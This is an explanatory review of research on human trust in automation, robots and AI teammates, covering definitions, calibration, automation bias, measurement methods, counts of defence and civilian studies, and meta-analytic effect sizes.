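# Trust in human-machine teams: what research exists and what shapes it

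## What trust in a machine teammate means and how it is measured

Researchers in psychology, engineering and computer science study how far people trust the automated systems, robots and artificial intelligence (AI) they work with, and how that trust affects the work. A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more machines with a shared goal and tasks that depend on each other. This broad definition covers a pilot and an autopilot, as well as a radiologist and a program that analyses X-rays.

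Researchers took up the topic because people sometimes trust machines too much and sometimes too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely used review, describes how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. In the 1970s, the engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested that trust might govern how people deal with automation much as it governs how they deal with each other, and most later work builds on that idea.

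### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 119 radiologists at 12 breast cancer screening sites in Germany. The radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use an AI system. The software tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal in the radiologist's worklist. Otherwise she read the images without its help. If she found nothing suspicious but the software rated the images highly suspicious, an alert marked the region in question. She then reviewed her decision and accepted or rejected the suggestion.

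The alert appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses.

Trust here is the radiologist's attitude, meaning how far she expects the software to help her find cancers she would otherwise miss. Trustworthiness is how far the software deserves that trust, which depends on how often its alerts and "normal" tags are right. Reliance is what she does. The 1,077 acceptances are a count of reliance and a poor guide to trust, because a radiologist might accept an alert she doubts when a second look is quick and missing a cancer could do serious harm. The other 1,156 alerts don't show distrust either. Only about 19% of the accepted alerts ended in a cancer diagnosis, so a radiologist with an accurate view of the software would expect plenty of false alarms and dismiss some of them.

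### Two definitions of trust

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They borrow a chain from social psychology in which beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Often circumstances don't allow it. For example, an operator may trust a system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust much. Anyone who calls the behaviour itself "trust" overlooks these other causes.

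Vulnerability matters in this definition. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, argue that without uncertainty and risk, certainty and control take the place of trust. The stakes can differ for people doing nearly the same job. In the German programme, two radiologists read every examination independently, and a conference reviews any case that either finds suspicious. At the US institution described in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026), the AI output is only advice and the interpreting radiologist makes the final recall decision, with no formal arbitration. The American radiologist would therefore risk more by relying on the software than a German radiologist with the same opinion of it.

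*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a study of military AI from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines trust more narrowly, as a person's confidence that a system's conclusions are reliable and that it can perform specified tasks and accomplish defined goals. This definition has the practical advantage of covering software that only gives advice as well as robots that act. But it doesn't require the person to have anything at stake. Someone can be confident in a weather forecast when none of their plans depend on the weather. The definition also doesn't specify whose goals the system serves. A worker might not trust a monitoring system precisely because they are sure it does exactly what it was built to do.

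Lee and See can account for that worker because they name three kinds of information on which trust can rest: what the machine does and how reliably (performance), how it works and whether its methods suit the situation (process), and why its designers built it (purpose). The definition in *Trusted Partners* rests almost wholly on performance. Lee and See acknowledge that their own definition also leaves out which of a machine's functions the person trusts and whether the machine deserves that trust, so they have to add both points separately. The narrower definition in *Trusted Partners* is easier to turn into a question with a checkable answer, such as how often the system will be right, but Lee and See's better explains why a user who is confident of the answer may still hesitate to rely on the system.

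The organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, whose 1995 account many automation researchers have adopted, treat trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which makes it an intention. *Trust Us*, a conference paper on trust in AI, reconciles this with Lee and See's view of trust as an attitude by proposing that people form the intention by weighing the attitude against the risk they perceive. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, list studies that treat trust as an attitude, a belief, an expectation, a judgement, a willingness, a kind of confidence, or reliance itself. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) criticises policy documents for calling for trust in AI with almost no exploration of what the people who must trust it mean by the word.

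### Tools and teammates

The machines in this research differ in ways that affect what a person is trusting. Automation takes over a function a person used to perform, within a narrow task that its designers programmed in advance. *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Lewis, Sycara and Walker, 2018) describes autonomous systems as having a degree of self-government and being able to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. AI that learns from data acquires its behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Konaev and colleagues note that such systems, especially those using deep neural networks, often reach conclusions in ways that people cannot easily follow. Users can in principle learn the rules of rule-based automation, but with a learned system they mostly have to watch what it does.

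Autonomy and learning need not go together. The mammography software was built with machine learning, but it has no authority to recall a patient. The literature still blurs the distinction. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, count learning among the features of autonomy, though they concede that the boundary between automation and autonomy depends partly on who is judging.

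They illustrate the difference between a tool and a teammate with a military pilot. The pilot sets the autopilot's heading and altitude much as one picks a floor in a lift, but would probably balk at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted human wingman. The pilot's life depends on the machine in both cases. But the autopilot performs a rigid function that the pilot can predict and verify, whereas flying with the drone means giving up control and believing that it will help when the plan goes wrong.

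Lyons and colleagues conclude that a human-autonomy team needs five things. The machine must have agency, meaning the ability and authority to act by itself. It must communicate, and its communication must let the human understand its intent. Human and machine must share a mental model, a common picture of the task, the division of labour and the team's strengths and weaknesses. Each must also depend on the other's work. McNeese, in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, adds that the machine should fill its own role on the team. A definition in slides published by the National Academies also requires recognition of each human and each agent as a distinct member. Under this definition, membership depends partly on how people see the machine, which varies. In one survey that Lyons and colleagues describe, about a third of workers regarded the intelligent technology they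 used as a teammate.

Some researchers reject the word "teammate" for machines. The Human-AI-Robot Teaming Technical Group of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society summarises their case in a discussion post, which says that these systems cannot do what a teammate does because they lack robust mental models and have limited self-awareness. The usual reply is that a search-and-rescue dog also lacks human cognition and yet works in a team with its handler. This is a good answer to the claim that teammates must have human minds, but a weaker one to the complaint about mental models, because a handler and a trained dog do seem to share a working picture of the search. Konaev and colleagues judged in 2021 that intelligent systems were "still largely tools and not true teammates", but they were judging the systems of that year, not what machines could ever become.

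Lyons and colleagues argue that close cooperation draws on social habits that people evolved for dealing with each other, including judging whether a partner means well. If they are right, the label "teammate" matters to trust researchers because predictability may be enough for trust in a tool but not in a teammate. By their five criteria, the mammography program is a tool, even though it and the radiologist form a team in the broad sense.

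### Calibration, automation bias and algorithm aversion

Researchers usually want a person's trust to match what the machine can do in the task at hand, rather than to be as high as possible. They call this match calibration. Suppose a system is right in 80% of cases, but Anna expects it to be right in 95% and Ben in 60%. Over 100 cases, the system makes 20 errors. Anna expects only 5, so she sees little reason to check and will tend to let wrong answers through. Ben expects 40, so he will tend to throw out correct answers. Lee and See call Anna's condition overtrust and Ben's condition distrust. Overtrust can lead to misuse of the machine, and distrust can lead to disuse.

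How much the mismatch reduces accuracy depends on how well Anna and Ben would each do alone. Assume for simplicity that Anna always follows the system and Ben never does. If Anna would be right in 85% of cases by herself, deferring lowers her accuracy to 80%. If Ben would be right in 70%, refusing leaves him ten percentage points below what he would achieve by following the system. If their abilities were swapped, Anna would gain by deferring and Ben would be right to refuse, even though both would be as badly calibrated as before.

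A user can know a system's average accuracy and still misjudge how far to trust it in particular cases. For example, a system that is right in 95% of 200 easy cases and 50% of 100 hard ones gives 240 correct answers out of 300, or 80% overall. A user who expects 80% every time trusts it too little on the easy cases and far too much on the hard ones. Lee and See therefore add two further properties of trust. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. A user who expects 82% accuracy on the easy cases and 78% on the hard ones has poor resolution. Raees and Papangelis adopt a related definition for behaviour, under which reliance is appropriate only when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

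Automation bias means relying on a machine more than is warranted. It leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is following the machine's wrong advice, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman purely because of a false alert. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour because the software tagged the images as normal.

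Konaev and colleagues describe a flight simulator experiment that tested 25 pilots for both. An automated alert warned of an engine fire while the other engine readings were normal and nothing else suggested trouble. Every pilot shut the engine down. The experimenters also introduced unannounced errors, such as wrongly loaded altitude clearances, and the pilots missed these and other automation failures 55% of the time. The false fire alarm shows that trained people may act on an alert even when evidence in front of them contradicts it. But a single false alarm in a simulator can't establish how often pilots make such errors in the air, and a pilot has good reason to take a fire warning seriously.

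Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which a person rejects a machine's advice when following it would have been better. Konaev and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer human forecasts even though algorithms generally forecast more accurately. Because the advice may have been bad or the person may have known more, a rejection counts as algorithm aversion only if some standard shows that the advice was worth taking. Dislike of algorithms is one possible cause, and Raees and Papangelis also mention people's belief in their own ability to decide without help.

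### Three layers of trust

The most common way to sort the causes of trust comes from Hoff and Bashir's (2015) review, also titled *Trust in automation*. It covers 127 experiments, published between 2002 and mid-2013, in which people used an automated system to reach a goal, and it divides the variation in trust into three layers.

Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines before encountering a particular one. It varies with age, personality and culture. Konaev and colleagues cite a global survey of 18,000 adults in which 70% of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25% in the United States. Situational trust depends on the task, the surroundings and the person's current state. People in emergencies or handling several tasks at once tend to trust a machine's recommendations too much, even when other signs suggest the machine is wrong. Learned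 trust comes from experience, training and what a person has heard about a system. For instance, experienced pilots and air traffic controllers who have worked with highly reliable automation are worse at detecting malfunctions when the automation is in charge than when they control the system by hand.

The influence of each layer changes over time. Someone new to a machine has little to go on except their own disposition and the machine's reputation. Kohn and colleagues note that disposition matters less as the person gains experience with the machine. The layers can also raise or lower trust together, as Konaev and colleagues show with a fatal accident from the Iraq war.

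On April 2, 2003, a US Patriot battery, part of a highly automated missile defence system, misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. A tactical director ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The system was in automatic engagement mode, so readying the launchers made it fire within seconds. The missile killed the pilot. Investigators partly blamed the operators' "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". Konaev and colleagues find all three layers of trust in the episode. The operators were young and junior (dispositional), they feared chemical attacks on advancing troops (situational), and their training had given them too little practice in telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles (learned). The Army's air defence culture also encouraged over-trust in technology.

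The training and the fear of attack together are a persuasive explanation. The explanation based on disposition is weaker, because youth and low rank are not evidence that these operators were inclined to trust machines, and no one measured whether they were.

### How researchers measure trust

Trust is an attitude, which researchers can't observe directly, so they infer it from what people report, what they do, or how their bodies respond. Kohn and colleagues sort the methods into these three groups and ask which part of the trust process each one measures.

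Questionnaires are the most common measure of trust. In the simplest, people rate how much they agree with one statement, such as "I trust the agent". Lewis and colleagues describe a longer, 12-item scale, whose developers asked people for words and then looked for clusters among them. What a questionnaire measures depends on its items and when people answer them. Questions about machines in general, asked before people encounter a particular one, measure dispositional trust. Questions about a system's competence measure how trustworthy it seems. Questions asked during or after use come closer to measuring trust in Lee and See's sense, as it is at that moment. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) points out that many questionnaires mix items about attitudes with items about intentions, so a single score can reflect both.

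Behavioural measures record reliance, such as how often people accept a machine's advice or how far they move their first answer towards its suggestion. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2024) also lists delegation, decision time and how closely people supervise the system. The German screening study recorded reading times, though it did not set out to study trust. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations that the software had tagged as normal, 30 seconds on unclassified ones, and 99 seconds on those that triggered the alert system. The short times may reflect reliance on the tag, or normal images may just be quicker to read. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) notes that people's behaviour sometimes differs from what they say about their trust.

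Bodily measures record signs of arousal, attention and mental effort. They include skin conductance, which rises with sweating, and electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity in the brain through sensors on the scalp. Some laboratories use brain scans that track blood oxygen, and others classify facial expressions. Researchers can collect many of these signals continuously while a person works, without interrupting to ask questions, but they still have to infer trust from them. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* reports, for example, that lower skin conductance goes with higher trust in automation, but lower conductance indicates that a person is calmer or less burdened, and trust is only one possible reason for that.

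## How much research there is, and on what

Some researchers call trust in human-machine teams a neglected subject, while others have found enough studies for systematic reviews. They are often counting different things, such as defence projects, experiments with automation, or papers with "human-AI team" in the title.

### The 2020 count of US defence research

Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020), in *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, counted how many US defence research efforts mentioned trust. They worked at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published *Trusted Partners* four months later. They used the fiscal year 2020 budget books, in which the Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) explain their research plans to Congress. They included only basic, applied and advanced research, not the later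 stages of developing and testing equipment.

The books describe 2,312 small units of such research, which the researchers called components. They searched the descriptions for two lists of keywords, one for autonomy and one for AI. The autonomy list, which included "robot", "unmanned" and "human-machine", matched 789 components. The AI list, which included "neural network" and "computer vision", matched 287. The word "trust" appeared in 18 of the autonomy components (2.3%) and 11 of the AI components (3.8%).

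The two groups together contain 878 different components (789 + 287 − 198), because 198 matched both lists. Between 18 and 29 of them (2.1% to 3.3%) mention trust, depending on how many of the 11 AI components that mention it are also among the 18 autonomy components that do.

These percentages are low partly because the keyword lists were so broad. The autonomy list included "algorithm" and "automatic", and the AI list included "image processing" and "machine translation". The totals therefore include a lot of work unlikely to mention trust, such as Army research on how targets and their backgrounds appear to recognition software. A fairer comparison would use only the components in which people work with machines. Konaev and colleagues considered this, but could find no set of keywords that would pick out those components without missing many or adding unrelated ones. The true share is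 unknown, but if 200 of the 789 autonomy components involved human-machine teams and all 18 mentions of trust were among them, it would be 9% rather than 2.3%.

Counting a word can also mislead about the components that do contain it. One Air Force project, "Human Trust and Interaction", was plainly research on trust, since it aimed to "understand, quantify, and calibrate trust factors" in how airmen deal with autonomous systems. DARPA, on the other hand, described a project to build machines that would act as "trusted partners to human operators", and listed abilities such as understanding speech and answering questions. A search that matches "trusted" as well as "trust" would count both projects equally, whatever their budgets.

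The larger risk is that the count misses relevant work. In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev and colleagues acknowledge that many descriptions instead use related words, including assurance, reliability, robustness, predictability, explainability and transparency, which they treat as elements of trust but not synonyms for it. This seems right for robustness and reliability. A DARPA programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception may produce machines that deserve more trust, but it won't show whether soldiers notice the improvement or use the machines differently. Explainability is harder to exclude, because a project that tests which explanations help an operator decide when to accept a machine's advice is a study of trust. The count would still omit it if its description didn't use the word.

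The budget books have other weaknesses. The descriptions are short, and each service writes them in its own style. Programme managers may have added fashionable AI terms to projects that have little to do with AI, which would inflate the totals. The books are public, so the count can't include classified projects.

Other evidence shows that the US military pays for research on trust. The review by Lyons and colleagues has four authors, two of whom worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory. Part of the same laboratory commissioned the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which has a full chapter on trust. The Army's own laboratory has studied soldiers' trust in automated driving. The count is good evidence that few public descriptions of early-stage defence research named trust as a subject in 2020, but not of how much research on trust the military was doing. But the researchers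 who did the count also read the descriptions by hand and showed their analysis to specialists, some of them inside the Department of Defense, who largely agreed that there was a gap.

### Why defence researchers might neglect trust

Konaev and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. One is that defence research reflects the wider field, which has studied trust in automation extensively but trust in autonomous systems and AI far less. In 2021, Lyons and colleagues likewise described researchers as only beginning to move from automation to teams with autonomous machines.

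The other explanation is that trust is abstract and hard to measure, so defence researchers prefer to improve the machine and hope that trust will follow. For example, a soldier driving in a partly automated convoy needs to know what the system will do if it meets an obstacle. Developers can require the system to explain this in plain language, and then test whether it does. Finding out whether a tired driver believes the explanation, and whether she should, requires a different kind of study and different specialists.

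Civilian researchers show a similar preference. In *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023) sorted the literature on human-AI teams into five clusters. One dealt mainly with human factors that matter for teamwork, and the other four concentrated on technology. This supports the second explanation, but it also suggests that the preference is common to engineering in general rather than specific to the military.

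The two explanations can both be true. If the gap exists because the technology is new, it should shrink as researchers get access to capable AI systems, but better machines won't close it if it exists because engineers would rather study what they can specify and test.

Part of the gap seems to have still been open in early 2026. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) writes that scholars have yet to explore systematically what shapes military trust in AI, especially at the strategic level, where leaders debate whether to use force abroad. Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, says earlier researchers mostly studied public support for drones, and only a handful studied soldiers' attitudes to them. He tried to fill the gap with a survey experiment with senior officers.

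This claim covers only military personnel and AI that advises on strategy, so it is compatible with a large literature on pilots and cockpit automation. Lushenko also quotes a much broader remark by other researchers, that trust "has received little analytical attention" in scholarship on AI, which is hard to reconcile with the reviews described below. The military gap has begun to narrow. Lushenko cites a 2025 study of senior British officers' attitudes to AI in decision-making. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study from the same year, randomly assigned 62 military cadets to work for three months with either a human or a robotic assistant on tasks such as threat analysis.

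### Reviews with a hundred studies or more

There is a good deal of research on trust in automation. By mid-2013, Hoff and Bashir had found 127 experiments, reported in 101 papers, for their review. They included only experiments in which people used an automated system and researchers measured how trust, or behaviour related to it, varied with another factor. Since then, other researchers have combined the results of many such experiments in meta-analyses. The National Academies committee wrote of "myriad studies" on what leads people to trust technology.

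There is also a substantial literature on teams that include AI. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 peer-reviewed studies from 2015 to 2025 that reported experiments with people. The reviewers searched five databases for "human-AI teaming", "human-AI collaboration" and variants of these terms, and selected the studies from the 957 unique records they found, plus eight more from reference lists. Trust was the second most common topic in these studies, after performance and ahead of explainability, decision-making and team processes. The review also lists more than a dozen earlier reviews, including one on how researchers define trust in autonomous teammates and what influences it.

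The 127 and the 104 cannot meaningfully be added together or compared. Hoff and Bashir's experiments all concerned trust, but they involved automation from before 2013. Kargarnovin and colleagues collected studies of human-AI teams on any topic. Their summary list often shows trust alongside decision-making, explainability or ethics, so trust may have been a side question in some of these studies. They also did not score the quality of individual studies, because the methods varied too much for a single scale. Their review therefore gives a good idea of how often researchers have studied trust in human-AI teams, but not of the quality of that research.

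Both reviews probably understate the amount of research, because researchers use many names for the same subject, and a search for one name will miss much of the work that uses the others. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, point out that researchers often take their definition of a human-AI team from a 2022 review by O'Neill and colleagues, which uses the term "human-autonomy teaming". Others write about human-agent or human-robot teams.

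The literature is also growing quickly. Hughes and Habli found 54 experimental studies under the label "human-AI team" up to April 2025, most published in the previous two years. A judgement from 2020 or 2021 that trust in AI teammates was little studied may now be out of date.

### What reviewers find when they read the papers

A paper's title can suggest evidence that the paper doesn't contain. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, examined how much a review changes when the reviewers read every paper in full. They gathered 419 records on human-AI teams and AI-supported collaboration and chose 86 to read. From titles, abstracts and similar information, they expected 74 of these to be core studies or close to it. A core study had to report direct evidence, for example from an experiment or a deployed system, about an identifiable arrangement of people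 and AI.

After reading the papers, the readers moved 36 of the 74 out of the core group. Sixteen of these helped explain how teams might work but reported no concrete arrangement that could support the claim in question. Twelve were reviews or theory. In the remaining eight, the readers could not tell how people and AI had been arranged. Four of the 12 papers that had seemed borderline turned out to be core studies, bringing the final total to 42.

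The audit also found that readers could tell who saw the AI's output in only 20 of the 86 papers. In another 45, they could tell that the AI was visible but not to whom. If only the leader of a team sees a warning from an AI system, her colleagues have to decide whether to trust her account of it, but if everyone sees it, they can judge the warning for themselves and watch how the others react. Unless a paper specifies who saw the output, readers can't tell whether participants trusted the machine or the person who passed on its message.

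The reclassification rate of 36 out of 74 (49%) can't be generalized to all research on human-AI teams, because Shi and colleagues did not choose their 86 papers at random. They chose papers to cover six kinds of setting, including pairs, classrooms, clinics and oversight bodies, and concentrated on those where they thought mistaken comparisons would matter most. After a first batch of 57 papers, they added 29 more for settings with too few examples. The rate may be higher or lower among the 333 records they did not audit, and Shi and colleagues say that their counts describe only the 86 papers.

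This audit also doesn't justify halving Kargarnovin and colleagues' total of 104. They had already required an experiment with people and excluded proposals without results, which would have removed many of the papers that Shi and colleagues reclassified.

The labels are also somewhat uncertain. When two trained coders independently classified the human arrangement in the same 16 papers, they agreed on nine. Another pair agreed on seven of 15. The lead researcher then settled the disputed cases. The categories may have been too vague, or the papers may have been unclear about who was in their teams. If the papers were unclear, the disagreement supports the audit's main point.

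Using AI to sort the papers by title and abstract doesn't solve the problem. Shi and colleagues gave two language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the titles and any available abstracts, and ran each model twice with slightly different information. All four runs gave the same answer about the human arrangement in 59 papers, but in 20 of those (34%) that answer differed from the label the researchers assigned after reading the full text. The models were also much better at recognising pairs than groups of people, so a quick automated survey could make the research on groups look even thinner than it is.

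### Five kinds of team under one name

Hughes and Habli approached the same literature from the psychology of human teams. They searched three databases for "human-AI team" and its variants and found 252 papers that used the term. They excluded 111 of these, which used it only to mean the combined performance of people and AI and gave no further information about the set-up. Further exclusions left 53 papers with 54 experimental studies.

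They classified each study by how the team members depended on each other, whether members could swap roles, who led and how information flowed. Five combinations of these features each occurred at least three times and together account for 42 of the 54 studies.

| Type of team | Members | How they work | Example | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | One person, one AI | The AI recommends and the person decides | Sorting photographs of objects and dog breeds | 18 |
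| Ad hoc dependency | At least three | Members have different roles and share the leadership | An AI navigator, a human pilot and a human photographer fly a reconnaissance mission | 11 |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | One person, one AI | Each needs the other to finish the task, and one leads | A cooking game in which each player controls certain steps | 6 |
| Paired equanimity | One person, one AI | Both do the same job and share the leadership | Scoring goals together in a video game | 4 |
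| Group equanimity | At least three | All do the same job and share the leadership | Several people and an AI agree on answers to a quiz | 3 |

People have to trust something different in each of these arrangements. Someone sorting photographs has to decide whether the AI's label is right, and can look at the picture to check. The video game player has to judge whether the AI will be in position for a pass, and finds out only after passing the ball. The pilot in the reconnaissance team depends on the AI navigator for a route, and a human colleague depends on both of them.

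Hughes and Habli conclude that lessons from one type are unlikely to transfer to a very different one. This may be too pessimistic for trust, since people very likely care about reliability in both the photograph task and the video game. But a finding about how to word a recommendation has no obvious use in a game where the AI never makes one. Reviewers combining results on trust should therefore check what the person was trusting the machine to do, as well as whether the paper calls the machine a teammate.

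Hughes and Habli calculate that a strict definition of a human-AI team would exclude 25 of the 54 studies, including all 18 studies of AI assistants. Under that definition, the AI must have abilities of its own and people must see it as a teammate rather than a tool. The studies of AI assistants all still count under the broader definition of a human-machine team, but most of what we can learn from them is about taking advice.

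### Pairs and groups

The research is most uneven in the number of people per team. In 34 of the 54 studies, one person worked with one AI, and in another five, one person worked with several AI agents. Only 15 studies had two or more people in any condition, going by the team sizes that Hughes and Habli list.

This proportion is uncertain because one researcher did the screening and coding alone, and because the search left out papers on "human-agent" and "human-autonomy" teams, some of which may involve larger crews. Shi and colleagues' sample contains 27 pairs and 23 groups of human peers, but it can't correct the figure because they deliberately looked for groups.

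Two medical studies in their audit show why the number of people matters. In one, endoscopists (doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera) reviewed videos of suspicious tissue with and without advice from an AI system, so the only trust involved was each doctor's trust in the system. In the other, doctors and nurses worked with an AI agent in simulated intensive care teams of four.

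Suppose the agent in such a team recommends a treatment. The senior doctor would rate her trust in the agent at 9 out of 10, and a nurse would rate his at 3. The average of 6 describes neither of them and doesn't predict what the team will do, which depends on whether the nurse voices his doubts and whether the doctor takes him seriously. Both depend on trust between the two people. If the nurse keeps quiet, the team follows the advice, and a researcher who records only the team's decision will see reliance but no sign of his distrust. The nurse might also come to rely on the agent because he trusts the doctor's judgement, without ever checking the agent's advice himself. These interactions can't occur when one doctor watches a video alone.

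Shi and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state whether they mean trust in the AI, trust between human teammates, trust in the mixed team as a whole, or trust in the organisation that uses the system. The papers' wording does not help readers tell these apart. Researchers used words such as "teamwork" or "coordination" to describe their outcomes or claims in 14 of the 27 studies of pairs and 20 of the 23 studies of human groups. Someone who searches for evidence on teamwork will therefore find both kinds of study.

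The National Academies committee had identified much the same gap in 2022. It found too little research on how the organisation and social setting around an AI system affect trust, including how people negotiate their goals. The committee's chapter on trust presents a model of how trust develops between two partners over repeated encounters. The committee acknowledges that the model doesn't cover larger groups or the way distrust might spread through a network by reputation.

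The committee also objected to defining trust narrowly as whatever makes people rely on a machine or comply with it. Reliance is a sensible measure when a machine has one fixed job. It is less informative when the partners want different things, and the committee noted that most research assumes they share a goal. For example, a drone watching the road ahead of a patrol might leave to help another unit because headquarters has information the patrol lacks. The patrol may stop trusting the drone even though it performed perfectly, because it served someone else's priorities.

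To study cases like this, the committee suggested that researchers list each partner's choices and what each would gain or lose depending on the other's choice. This would show whether two experiments with different stories pose the same problem. In some situations both partners want the same result and only have to time their actions, while in others one must give something up for the team. The committee proposed measuring trust by whether people and machines cooperate even when they lose something by it. It also wanted researchers to measure distrust separately rather than treat it as a low score for trust.

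These recommendations reflect an expert committee's judgement rather than a count, but the later finding that most experiments involve a single person is consistent with them. Researchers have started working on the problem. *Addressing the Spread of Trust and Distrust in Distributed Human-AI Teaming Constellations* describes work on how an AI teammate changes trust between the humans in a team, and whether it matters if most members are people or machines.

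The amount of research on trust in human-machine teams depends on the kind of trust and the kind of team. By 2013, researchers had run well over a hundred experiments on one person's trust in an automated system, and trust is among the most common topics in research on human-AI teaming. There is little research on groups in which several people must trust both an AI system and each other, and in early 2026 there was still little on military trust in AI that advises on strategy. For US defence research as a whole, the 2020 count shows only that programme descriptions rarely used the word "trust". Explanations of what causes trust are therefore best supported for one person working with one machine.

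## The view that the machine's performance matters most

The simplest account of trust in machines is that people trust machines that work well, so designers can earn trust by building better ones. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) provides quantitative support for this view. Hancock and colleagues concluded that a robot's features, above all its performance, influence trust more than the user or the surroundings do. They considered this fortunate because designers can change a robot's performance directly.

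They illustrate the idea with two military robots. In 2007, the US military deployed a robot called SWORD in Iraq to support combat operations. It was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to behave safely. A bomb disposal unit, by contrast, thought so highly of its robot that it named it Sgt. Talon, promoted it and awarded it Purple Hearts. Performance is the obvious difference between the two robots, but experience could also explain part of the contrast, because the bomb disposal unit had seen its robot at work, while the soldiers in Iraq had never used SWORD in the field.

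### How researchers compare causes of trust

One laboratory may ask people to rate their trust from 1 to 7 and another from 0 to 100, so a meta-analysis needs a common scale. Hancock and colleagues used two common scales.

The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two things vary together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It would be 1 if trust rose in a perfectly straight line with a robot's reliability, and 0 if the two had no straight-line relationship. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in trust that goes along with variation in reliability, so an r of 0.5 corresponds to a quarter of the variation.

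Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. Suppose people who worked with a dependable robot rate their trust at 64 out of 100 on average, people who worked with a faulty one rate it at 50, and the standard deviation in each group is 20. Then d = (64 − 50) / 20 = 0.7. The groups still overlap a good deal. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the first group will trust their robot more than a random person from the second about 69% of the time.

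Hancock and colleagues treated an r of 0.10 as small, 0.25 as medium and 0.40 as large, and a d of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 likewise. A d from a randomized experiment is better evidence of a cause than a correlation is. For example, trust may correlate with how reliable people think a robot is partly because those who already like it overlook its mistakes.

### The 2011 results for robots

Hancock and colleagues found 29 papers from 1996 to 2010 on people's trust in robots, leaving out software that only gives advice. Ten of the papers supplied 69 correlations, and 11 supplied 47 experimental comparisons. The researchers sorted the possible causes of trust into those related to the robot, the human and the environment, which included the team and the task. They split the robot's features into performance, such as reliability and false alarms, and other attributes, such as how human it looks and how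 close it stands.

Across all causes, the average correlation with trust (r) was 0.26 and the average standardized difference in trust (d) was 0.71. Performance had the strongest correlation, at 0.34, which accounts for about 12% of the variation in trust (0.34²). The correlation was 0.09 for human factors and 0.11 for the environment, or about 1% of the variation each.

Hancock and colleagues' table gives confidence intervals (ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.00 to 0.19 for the association between human factors and trust, and 0.02 to 0.20 for environmental factors. They write that both intervals include zero, and they infer that neither set of factors is strongly associated with trust. However, the interval for environmental factors excludes zero, which suggests a weak but real relationship.

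Performance also had the largest effect in the experiments, with a d of 0.71. For two groups of equal size, this corresponds to an r of about 0.33, so the experimental and correlational results agree closely on performance. They agree less well on the other causes. The environment and the robot's other attributes each had a d of 0.47, equivalent to an r of about 0.23, but their correlations with trust were only 0.11 and 0.03.

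Some of these averages come from only two experiments each. The two behind the d for performance gave similar results (0.71 and 0.74). The d for human factors is close to zero (−0.02), even though one of its two experiments found a large difference (−0.88). The other, which gave +0.01, must have received about 97% of the weight.

Averages also summarise differences between kinds of people poorly, because these differences have no natural direction. Suppose one experiment finds that older people trust a robot much less than younger people do, and another finds that extroverts trust it much more than introverts do. The two effects could average out to zero, even though personal characteristics mattered a great deal in both experiments. This problem hardly arises with performance, since almost everyone would expect better performance to raise trust.

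The correlations for performance have a different weakness. Sampling error, the chance variation that comes from testing a limited number of people, accounts for only about 3% of the variation among the five studies' results. The rest suggests that performance mattered much more in some studies than in others, although Hancock and colleagues note that such estimates are unstable with few studies. Their interval for performance, 0.25 to 0.43, would be much wider if it allowed for this variation. They also caution that human factors may have appeared weak only because researchers had collected too little data on them.

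### Similar people and very different robots

The main objection to ranking causes in this way is that an effect size depends on how much the cause varies in the study. An experimenter can make one robot flawless and another wrong 40% of the time, but she can't give a participant a different personality or 20 years' experience. If she recruits students from her own university, they will also be much alike in age, education and familiarity with technology. Reliability will then seem to matter a lot and personal differences very little, even if both matter equally outside the laboratory. Statisticians call this problem restriction of range.

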